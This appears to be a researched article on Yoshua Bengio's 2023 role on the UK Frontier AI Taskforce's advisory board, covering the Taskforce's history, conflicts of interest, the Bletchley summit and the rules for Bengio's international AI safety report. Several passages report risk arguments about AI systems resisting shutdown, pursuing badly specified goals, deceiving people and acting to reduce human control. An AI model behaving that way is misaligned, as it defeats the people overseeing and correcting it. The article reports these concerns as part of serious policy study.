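# Yoshua Bengio on the advisory board of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023

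## The Frontier AI Taskforce and Bengio's views in 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies today's AI. In September 2023 he joined the external advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the British government had set up that year to evaluate the risks of the most capable AI models. Eight weeks later, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government commissioned him to chair a review of the scientific evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. The order of events suggests that the first appointment may have led to the second. Judging whether it did requires knowing what the Taskforce was for and what Bengio had been telling the public and legislators before he joined.

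### From AI adoption to AI safety

The Taskforce began as an industrial project at least as much as a safety one. Ministers announced it in March 2023, in an update of the UK's security and foreign policy, and gave it £100 million in April. The government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, listed "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption among the aims. The Taskforce would work on foundation models, which are large AI systems that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. Ministers presented safety partly as a condition of adoption, arguing that businesses and the public would only use systems they trusted.

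The government modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had secured Covid-19 vaccines for the UK. It wanted the same speed and delegated authority, with a chair who reported to the Prime Minister.

By June the emphasis had moved to safety. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), delivered on 12 June, Rishi Sunak said the £100 million was for AI safety and was more than any other government was dedicating to it. One reason he gave was that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of risks, including extreme ones. Six days later the government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research ahead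 of the summit would be a key task for the coming months.

On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Most frontier systems were foundation models, but "foundation model" describes how developers build and use a system, while "frontier" describes how it compares with the best available. An unchanged model can therefore leave the frontier as better ones appear.

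The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, explained that the Taskforce's new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could pose significant risks to public safety and global security. The statement still listed public-sector uses of AI among the team's jobs, so the Taskforce kept only part of its April remit.

Hogarth argued for a government team on the grounds that, without outside tests, AI companies would be "marking their own homework", a phrase he used several times that month. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) used it in its first progress report, on 7 September, to argue that a neutral third party should develop the technical evaluations. Five days later, Hogarth gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).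 OpenAI had tested the model itself and then published a "system card", a document summarising the tests and the company's reasons for thinking release appropriate. Hogarth called this an earnest effort, but objected that the developer of a very powerful technology was also judging whether it was safe. The Taskforce would run its own evaluations, beginning with how models might aid cyberattacks and biological attacks, areas where the British state already employed experts.

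Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the team. The Taskforce followed ordinary government rules, though Hogarth called it a start-up inside government. DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior official, was accountable for the team's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and DSIT ministers were accountable to Parliament. The Taskforce was not a regulator and relied on the companies' promises to give it access to their models.

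### Staff, partners and access to models

Hogarth measured the team's growth by its researchers' combined years of experience. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years of experience in the field. By 7 September the researchers had more than 50 years between them. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report that they had 150 by 30 October.

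These figures show fast hiring. They add up the lengths of team members' careers, so one professor can count for as much as several young engineers, and they don't show what the team had tested. The Taskforce was still small. Hogarth told the Lords on 12 September that he had 10 researchers with real frontier expertise. He was competing for recruits with private companies that offered ten times the pay.

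Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence at the same hearing, was "a little annoyed" by talk of a lack of expertise in government. He had worked with government for seven years, including on its AI Council. His complaint has some merit, because although DSIT employed only one frontier specialist in June, the government had other experts it could consult. Lawrence described the funding as £100 million over five years, compared with a national research budget of around £7 billion a year. He also doubted the design, because he thought a central group could absorb technical knowledge quickly but would struggle to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

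Others questioned whether the work was broad enough. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked how a team of AI researchers could build guardrails for society. Hogarth replied that national security came first because delay there could be harmful, and that he was bringing in security expertise alongside the researchers. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI welcomed the Taskforce but wanted government to invest in smaller, open models too, as France was doing.

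By 30 October, the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, which supplied some of what its own team lacked. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to replicate and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour in models and on the loss of human control.

Access to the models came more slowly. In his June speech Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The Taskforce wanted to do work such as retraining models or examining their internal workings, which teaches a tester more than only sending prompts to a finished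 model. In September it wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", but at the end of October, more than four months after Sunak's announcement, it was still working with them "to secure" that access.

The first results were due at Bletchley Park. On the opening day of the summit, 1 November, the team planned to give 10-minute demonstrations on four areas of risk:

- misuse
- societal harm
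- loss of human control
- unpredictable progress

The Taskforce hoped its demonstrations would raise awareness among the governments present. Participants left with similar concerns. The UK government recorded in the chair's statement that they found misuse, loss of control and potential leaps in capability particularly pressing. This is only weak evidence that the demonstrations had an effect, because the UK had announced beforehand that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control.

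On 2 November, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak's government put the Taskforce on a permanent footing under that new name, with Hogarth still in the chair. (The AI Taskforce that Andy Burnham's government launched in July 2026 is a separate body, concerned mainly with growth and public services.)

### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had been an active investor in AI companies, some of which his team would have to assess or might want to hire. He told the Lords he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, and agreed to sell those that conflicted with the role. The job was unpaid, and he called the sales "reasonably expensive". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, thought publishing the arrangements would protect him, and Hogarth said he welcomed scrutiny.

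DSIT did not publish them that autumn. Munby (2023) replied to Stowell on 19 October that the signed agreement was commercially sensitive. She offered a summary instead, saying that she and Hogarth had examined his direct and indirect holdings in detail and were "putting in place" measures for each one. Hogarth was by then four months into the job, and Parliament had an assurance that the department was managing the conflicts but no list of the companies.

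The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later published the list in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which it updated in February 2025. His investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. He sold the first three at prices fixed as of June 2023, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope, although it was one of the Taskforce's 11 partners. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep non-public information from his outside businesses. These terms were strict on paper, but outsiders could not check them during the months when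 the Taskforce was choosing its partners and negotiating with Anthropic.

### Bengio's turn to AI risk

The Taskforce justified itself by its independence from AI companies, so a famous academic was clearly useful to it. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 he was scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. He also advised the Canadian government as co-chair of its Advisory Council on AI, and had helped draft the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

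His concern about catastrophic risk was newer. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) traced it to ChatGPT, which made him realise that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He said he had already read some of the arguments about AI safety, but began to take them seriously only when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He was recalling this two years later, so his account deserves some caution, but it fits his public acts in 2023. In March he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

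Bengio (2023) explained his reasoning to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. He had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it could plausibly take a few years to a couple of decades. The short end of that range worried him most, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare.

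Bengio worried about three kinds of harm. People could use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. A system could cause harm by accident, as when a lending algorithm discriminates against some applicants. And humans could lose control of a system. He explained this last danger by comparing an AI's goal to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. A capable AI with a badly specified goal could do the same. It might also resist being switched off, since it could not achieve most goals afterward.

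Bengio then named four points at which governments could act: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how much raw intellectual power the systems have, and how far they can act in the world. He asked for binding regulation with independent audits, far more safety research, and a network of secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. He also wanted an international treaty and a UN agency like the one for atomic energy.

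In the same testimony, he argued that governments needed to commit resources on the scale of space exploration and called the UK task force "a good example of how to initiate such a movement". He said this six weeks before the Taskforce announced him as an adviser, and his biography in the testimony lists no British role. The remark is the best evidence from the time of why he would have accepted, but it did not endorse British policy as a whole. He wanted rules that went "beyond voluntary guidelines" and preferred that neutral bodies, ideally outside government, run the defensive research, whereas the Taskforce belonged to a national government and relied on voluntary cooperation.

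Bengio developed the argument for state capacity in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper he published with Hinton and other colleagues on 24 October 2023, when he was already on the board. They warned that AI systems might outperform humans across many critical domains within this decade or the next. Nobody knew how to align such systems reliably with complex values. They argued that a system could gain power without scheming for it, because competition could push companies and armies to hand over decisions and cut back on costly human checks. The 24 authors included David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping the Taskforce plan its research.

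The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and his colleagues also wanted national institutions with strong technical expertise, and regulators with access to advanced models before release, so that they could test for abilities such as hacking or self-replication. The Taskforce had been hiring technical experts since June and had been promised early access to models. But the paper also called for legal powers that the Taskforce lacked. It said governments should require developers to register their models, hold developers liable for foreseeable harm, and be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally dangerous systems.

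## The external advisory board and its work before the summit

The Taskforce announced its external advisory board on 7 September 2023, the day it took its new name. Hogarth wanted experts in frontier AI to sit alongside people who dealt with threats to the country. The Frontier AI Taskforce listed seven first members in its progress report that day:

- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and Mila
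- Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and co-founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC)
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security, with 18 years in the civil service
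- Alex van Someren, Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, previously a technology entrepreneur and venture capital investor
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners and led the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research

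The board was "external" to the Taskforce more than to the government, since Keast-Butler, Collins and van Someren were serving officials and Clifford was the Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament on 19 September that Clifford would be vice-chair "to unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit". Bengio was therefore advising a team whose vice-chair was helping organise the event at which the government would commission his report. They had reason to talk, but there is no public record of what they discussed.

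Hogarth was proud of the board's mix of members. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had probably never sat on an advisory board together. He also said that Bengio "basically invented deep learning", a generous description, since Bengio shared a prize for that work with two other people.

In his statement on joining, which BusinessCloud quoted at length, Bengio said there had been massive investment in AI capabilities but "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public", through either safety research or governance. He credited the UK with "greatly needed leadership" in international coordination, citing both the summit and the Taskforce. He had made similar points to the US Senate in July. He did not say what he expected to do on the board. According to McGrath (2023), in *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join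 Sunak’s AI taskforce*, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the appointments a "huge vote of confidence" in Britain's standing on AI safety.

### Advice without stated powers

The government described the board's job in general terms. On 28 September, the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), that the board would "help to guide" the Taskforce's safety research ahead of the summit. According to the press announcement, each member would give "evidence-based advice" in their own field. Stokes-Lampard's employer, the University of Birmingham, expected members to play an "active role" that also covered public-sector uses of AI and the technology's effects on wider society.

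None of these accounts describes the board as having power to approve research, spend money or block a decision. Formal responsibility lay with Hogarth and DSIT. The board could probably only advise, although the government does not seem to have published a document confirming this. It did publish terms for another group, which advises the Government Digital Service on responsible AI, stating that the group was "advisory only" and that its advice was not binding.

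An MP asked in October 2023 for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and the older AI Council. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister, Scully (2023), described the Council's three-year limit on membership but gave no terms for the Taskforce. The government did not mention in its announcements whether advisory board members were paid. It also does not appear to have published minutes or dates of the board's meetings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven members met as a group in the eight weeks before Bletchley.

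DSIT also disclosed little about conflicts of interest. It said it had chosen the members after "robust due diligence", and the Taskforce promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy. But the department published Clifford's interests only in October 2024, in response to a freedom of information request (DSIT, *Response*, 2024). The register (DSIT, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*) lists a shareholding, since sold, in Faculty, one of the Taskforce's partner companies. It dates his board membership from 3 November 2023, which omits his eight weeks with the Taskforce.

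Journalists had raised possible conflicts of interest before the summit. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit The Citizens, reported that Google had given Mila $10 million in three grants since 2016. It also reported that David Krueger, who was helping to plan the Taskforce's research, had studied under Bengio. The article is openly hostile and treats any link to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety research, as suspect. The grants to Mila are weak evidence of bias in Bengio, who was then calling for strict rules on companies such as Google. Christiano's position was more awkward, because ARC, which he had co-founded, was also working with the Taskforce. The Citizens asked DSIT how its conflict rules applied to the board in practice and got no reply.

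### The Lords' objection and the end of the AI Council

In the House of Lords five days after the announcement, Hogarth defended the choice of board members. He had just praised the report of the Warnock inquiry, which preceded Britain's 1990 law on fertility treatment and embryo research, as an example of the state having enough expertise to steer a new technology. Baroness Harding replied that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, and that Hogarth's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Peers had spent much of the previous six months on online safety, which was largely about protecting vulnerable people in everyday life, and she asked whether the Taskforce would deal with such problems at all.

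Hogarth asked for patience, since he was 11 weeks into the job. He argued that the security work was urgent and that security failures also affected ordinary people, citing the WannaCry ransomware attack, which had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He then pointed to Stokes-Lampard, whom he had recruited to represent the front-line experience of a patient "having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT". He said the Taskforce would announce more members later. Harding accepted that he had answered her question but urged him to think about the broader social challenges.

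His argument about urgency is a good reason to study cyberattacks before other harms, but a weaker one for leaving ethicists off an advisory board, since one more member would hardly have slowed the research. Stokes-Lampard could tell the Taskforce how patients and doctors used AI, but that is not expertise in ethics. Camrose later told Parliament that the board drew on the "third sector", the British term for charities and non-profits. He was presumably thinking of ARC and Stokes-Lampard's medical academy.

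The promised members did not appear before the summit. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce did not mention the board. It did announce that Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, would help it evaluate AI's effects on society. This partly met Harding's objection, though Chowdhury was working with the research team and had no seat on the board. Any later appointments to the board seem to have gone unannounced.

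The government had also just wound down a broader advisory group, the AI Council. Set up in 2019, the Council had advised on data ethics, skills and regulation as well as national security, and had contributed to the National AI Strategy. Carter reports in *AI Council Winds Down as Member Terms Come to an End* that it last met on 21 June 2023, three days after the government named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce. In July, the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) update said that the members' terms were ending and that DSIT would set up a wider group to advise on all its work. Scully said the department had invited the Council's members to join this group, which would be separate from the Taskforce.

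Expiring terms don't fully explain the decision, since ministers could have appointed new members. The timing suggests they preferred a specialist team for AI safety and a looser pool of advisers for everything else. Neil Lawrence, a former member of the Council, told the Lords he was "very supportive" of the Taskforce's general approach. But he told The Record he had "strong suspicions" about the end of the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Another member of that board said it had kept minutes and worked transparently.

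### Bengio's review of the frontier AI paper

Bengio's best documented work for the British government before the summit was outside the board. In October 2023 he was one of eight experts who commented on the government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, a survey of capabilities and risks for the delegates at Bletchley.

Officials began with problems common to many risks. Developers cannot write a complex goal directly into code, so they train a model on examples and measures of human preference, which capture the goal only approximately. Testers cannot try every input, and they understand little of what happens inside a model. Companies also have too little reason to fix these problems, because society bears much of the harm their systems do, as it does with pollution. Competition makes this worse by rewarding whoever releases a product first.

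The paper's section on societal harms covered damage that AI could cause without anyone intending it. AI could fill the internet with false but convincing material, and 30% of UK adults who went online were already unsure whether information there was true or did not consider the question. It could also displace workers, although the paper described the effect on jobs as uncertain. Finally, it could repeat the prejudices in its training data. Deleting race or gender from the data does not usually solve this, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details.

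The government considered the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. On weapons, it said that models could already give tailored laboratory instructions, but that existing studies had not shown whether they helped an attacker more than a web search would, and that practical laboratory work remained a serious obstacle. AI was already saving skilled hackers time and making scams more persuasive. The government expected cyberattacks to become faster and larger in scale, but did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On disinformation, it cited an experiment in which people could identify text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

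The paper described two ways humans could lose control, which might reinforce each other. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI was cheaper or better, or because their competitors were doing so. Once an economy depended on these systems, taking back control would be difficult, even if no developer had wanted that result. Alternatively, an AI system might act to reduce human control. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against human countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from an unintended goal that greater influence would help it achieve. The models of 2023 showed early signs of relevant abilities, such as keeping up a lie in simple deception games, but according to the paper these were too weak to pose a significant risk. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly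 disputed risk".

Much of this resembles what Bengio was saying that year, particularly about badly specified goals and competitive pressure. But Christiano and many others in the field held similar views, so the resemblance does not show that Bengio shaped the text. The paper also differs from his position in places. Officials wrote that many researchers, "if not most", did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years, whereas Bengio thought it could plausibly happen much sooner. They asked for more research, while he also wanted binding rules.

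The other reviewers help explain the caution. Besides Bengio and Christiano, the UK government thanked:

- Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI
- William Isaac of Google DeepMind
- Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face
- Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute
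- John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York

Isaac and Solaiman had both worked on the social effects of AI, so this group had some of the expertise that Harding found missing from the board. Only Bengio and Christiano belonged to both the group and the board. They reviewed the paper as individuals, and there is no evidence that the board as a body discussed or approved it.

The paper's acknowledgements list Bengio as a reviewer. According to a disclaimer, the paper did not represent government policy or the views of the reviewers, "who only provided comments for consideration". The acknowledgements do not record what Bengio said or whether officials acted on it, but they show that the government was already using him to check a survey of scientific evidence. It gave him a larger version of this job at the summit.

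### The board after the summit

When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November, the UK government announced that the board would advise the new organisation. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee that day, Donelan (2023) wrote that AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that AISI took over only the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the UK's capabilities. The board was now attached to the work closest to Bengio's concerns. Stokes-Lampard's knowledge of how health services might use AI probably became less central.

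Hogarth thanked the board in May 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He described its members as national security, technical "and other specialists", and named Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins among them. He did not describe any advice they had given. By then Bengio was also chairing the international report, which AISI staffed.

AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the Technology Secretary told a Commons committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had included bias among the Institute's subjects at its launch, and Hogarth had told Harding that he would build capacity in other areas alongside security. The Institute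 had now moved further from what Harding wanted, at least on bias.

Bengio was probably still on the board in mid-2026. That June, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *About* page named him as its example of the "national security and machine learning leaders" who advised it, but the page is undated and the entry could be old. The board still existed in January 2026, when ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed Clifford as its vice-chair. Clifford later took a global lobbying role with Anthropic, a company whose models AISI tests. The Commons science committee objected to his plan to remain chair of ARIA. It is unclear whether he also kept his seat at AISI.

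Bengio also sits on the expert board of the Institute's Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists him as a member alongside the computer scientists Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln.

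## How the Bletchley summit commissioned a report from Bengio

Bengio had been on the advisory board for seven weeks when Rishi Sunak first publicly proposed an international report on AI. On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit ended, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society that the world had no shared understanding of the risks from AI. He wanted to take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate a "truly global expert panel" to publish a report on the state of AI science, but he did not mention a chair.

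On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a joint declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misused it or failed to control it. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to support an international research network. The declaration does not mention Bengio or a report. The countries agreed to the report a day after the declaration, although a UK government press release the following May, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), described it as "part of the landmark Bletchley Declaration".

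That agreement is recorded in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement that Britain issued on 2 November as chair of the summit. The UK had commissioned Bengio to chair the report, on these terms:

- It would review the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without producing new material.
- It would identify priorities for further research.
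- It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.
- It would appear before the next AI Safety Summit.

A group of leading AI academics would support Bengio, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise him. The UK would supply the Secretariat.

Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Montreal’s Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* that the government had announced no due date for the report, though South Korea was to co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France a full one after a year. By the next day, Bengio was working to the six-month timetable. He told Hemmadi (2023), in an interview for *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report*, that he would call on experts in ethics, biosafety, chemical weapons and the social sciences as well as AI. He also argued that companies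 should have to prove their systems safe to independent scientists before getting a licence. He could not recommend this in the report, but he thought governments could not regulate something "that they don't master", so a neutral review might still help bring about the rules he wanted.

Sunak had proposed that a panel of experts nominated by governments would publish the report, but within a week the Chair's statement gave the panel only an advisory role. In his closing remarks on 2 November, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he still described the agreement as one for a global panel "to publish" the report, and then announced that Bengio would chair its production. The government does not seem to have explained the change, which gave control of the text to a chair whom Britain had picked.

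### What the countries agreed and what the UK decided

In the Chair's statement, the countries "agreed to support the development of" a report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. Other British documents from the same day are less precise. According to the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), countries had agreed that Bengio would lead the work. According to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative", and DSIT had commissioned him.

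The people involved mostly described Bengio's role as a British appointment. Ministers told Parliament a week later that the UK had commissioned him (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, used the phrase "When I commissioned Professor Bengio" in the press release of May 2024. Bengio said he was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government" in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. He emphasised the other countries more in a later blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), where he wrote of an "international mandate" that followed a resolution by 30 countries.

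These accounts are compatible if the countries mandated the report and the UK chose its chair. Other governments had some warning. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, cited Bengio's selection as a sign of Canadian leadership when he spoke to Hemmadi before the announcement. The UK probably chose Bengio, told at least some of the other governments, and met no objection serious enough to stop it. There is no public record of a vote, a shortlist or a rival candidate.

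### The link with the advisory board

Bengio's two appointments may be linked, since DSIT housed the Taskforce and commissioned the report, and Donelan ran the department both times. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the board while preparing the summit for Sunak. Bengio had also just reviewed the government's discussion paper on frontier AI, which officials called "an initial step" towards a common understanding of the risks. The government therefore had good opportunities to judge him, but this does not show that it chose him for the report because of them.

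The press release of 2 November is better evidence. In it the UK government called Bengio "uniquely placed to lead this work" on the grounds that he was the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of Mila, and "an advisor to both the UK government and the UN". The government does not seem to have announced any other advisory role for him in Britain, so the reference to advising the UK government almost certainly means the board. The release also attributed to Bengio a complaint about investment in safety that closely matches his statement on joining the board in September, which a press officer may have reused.

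More formal documents do not mention the Taskforce's advisory board. The Chair's statement introduces Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Sunak called him a "Turing Prize Winner" and "godfather of AI", and Mila did not mention the Taskforce board either. These omissions are weak evidence against a link, because the UK was presenting the report as international and independent and had little reason to advertise that its chair already advised a British government team.

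A better argument against the link is that Bengio was an obvious candidate anyway. He was famous, worked outside both Britain and the AI companies, and had a UN role that suited a report for 30 governments. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, worked for Meta, one of the developers whose models the report would cover, and had publicly rejected warnings of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner, shared Bengio's fears, so the prize and those fears don't explain why the government chose Bengio over him. Bengio's UN role or his work for the Taskforce might explain it.

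No first-hand account fully explains why Bengio was chosen to produce the report. Donelan recalled what she had asked him to produce but did not say why she asked him. Sunak mentioned only his fame. In his blog post Bengio wrote that he had "been given the responsibility", without saying how. Hogarth and Clifford do not appear to have explained the choice in public. The most likely explanation is that Bengio's reputation got him both jobs, and that the board seat made him an easier choice for the report because ministers and officials already knew him. There is no evidence that they would have passed him over if he had not been on the board.

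### The rules of February 2024

The UK government published the report's rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). By then it had replaced "frontier" with "advanced" in the report's title. Governance researchers Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) later observed in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the UK had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the chair full editorial control.

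Bengio decided the scope of the report, though the panel could advise him on it. He then appointed the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. The Secretariat handled recruitment and could suggest people, but he made the final choice. He also had final authority over the content, including the wording.

Governments and the EU nominated 31 members of the panel, and the United Nations nominated one. Not all were officials. The UK government's published list includes Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission, but also Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The panel, chaired by Bengio, had to meet at least twice during the development of each report to give feedback on drafts. The Secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the edits.

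If members disagreed about the text, the rules set out what would happen:

1. Bengio and the Secretariat would try to bring the panel to a consensus.
2. If members still disagreed after their meetings, Bengio would decide.
3. The panel would then see a near-final version.
4. Members who still held a different view could have it noted in the report, in footnotes or an appendix.

A government's nominee could therefore argue with Bengio and put an objection on the record, but could not delete a sentence or delay publication. The rules also required Bengio to make clear where experts agreed and to present the debate objectively where they did not. Because the field was moving quickly, he could use work that had not been peer reviewed, but only from high-quality sources. Contributors had to be open about their interests.

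Bengio was largely the judge of whether he had met these standards. The rules contain no procedure for appealing his decisions or replacing him. This mattered more because he had a known position, having spent much of 2023 warning of catastrophe. A recorded dissent was some protection, since readers would see that a panel member thought he had got something wrong. Choosing writers and advisers who disagreed with him was probably better protection, but Bengio made those choices too.

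Another concern is that the Secretariat's staff worked for the British government. They organised the panel's comments, advised Bengio on whom to hire and helped make the text suitable for policymakers. They had no authority to overrule him, but they could still affect the text through how they summarised comments and managed edits, and the rules did not require them to publish the drafts or the comments.

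### A disputed sentence at the IPCC

Sunak and Bengio both said the IPCC had inspired the report, but governments have very different powers over the two. An IPCC assessment consists of a long scientific report and a short summary for policymakers. Governments "accept" the long report as a whole, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024). They "approve" the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. The IPCC's procedures also let governments settle the scope of a report before anyone writes it (IPCC, 2013).

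| | IPCC | Bengio's report, under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the chair? | Member governments, by election | The UK government |
| Who sets the scope? | Member governments | The chair, with the panel's advice |
| Who chooses the authors? | An elected bureau of experts, largely from nominations | The chair |
| Who settles the wording? | Governments, line by line, for the summary; authors for the chapters | The chair |
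| Are drafts and review comments public? | Yes, after the report is final | The rules do not require it |

A dispute from March 2023 shows the difference in practice. IPCC delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of their latest assessment. A draft sentence on how greenhouse gases had contributed to global warming named carbon dioxide and methane in parentheses. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the parentheses, while the United States wanted to keep the text as it was.

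New Zealand suggested "carbon dioxide followed by methane", which would have made the order of importance clear. The scientists accepted this, and Togo and Niger said it would help countries with few resources to set priorities. Saudi Arabia and China objected because the two gases differ in their short-term and long-term effects. The chair sent the dispute to a smaller group, which removed the gases from the sentence and put the exact contribution of each in a new footnote.

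If five members of Bengio's panel had objected to the same sentence, the Secretariat would have passed on their comments, and Bengio would have looked for wording that everyone could accept. He might well have arrived at the same footnote as at Interlaken, where the information about carbon dioxide and methane was moved out of the main text. But if the talks had failed, he could have kept the gases in the main text, and the five members could have asked for a footnote recording their objection.

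The IPCC's readers still got the facts in this case, and the footnote was more precise than the original. IPCC scientists also attend the negotiations to make sure that any change matches the full report. When Ecuador questioned the words "high confidence" in another paragraph and India asked to delete the whole sentence, the chair reminded delegates that the authors were responsible for such ratings.

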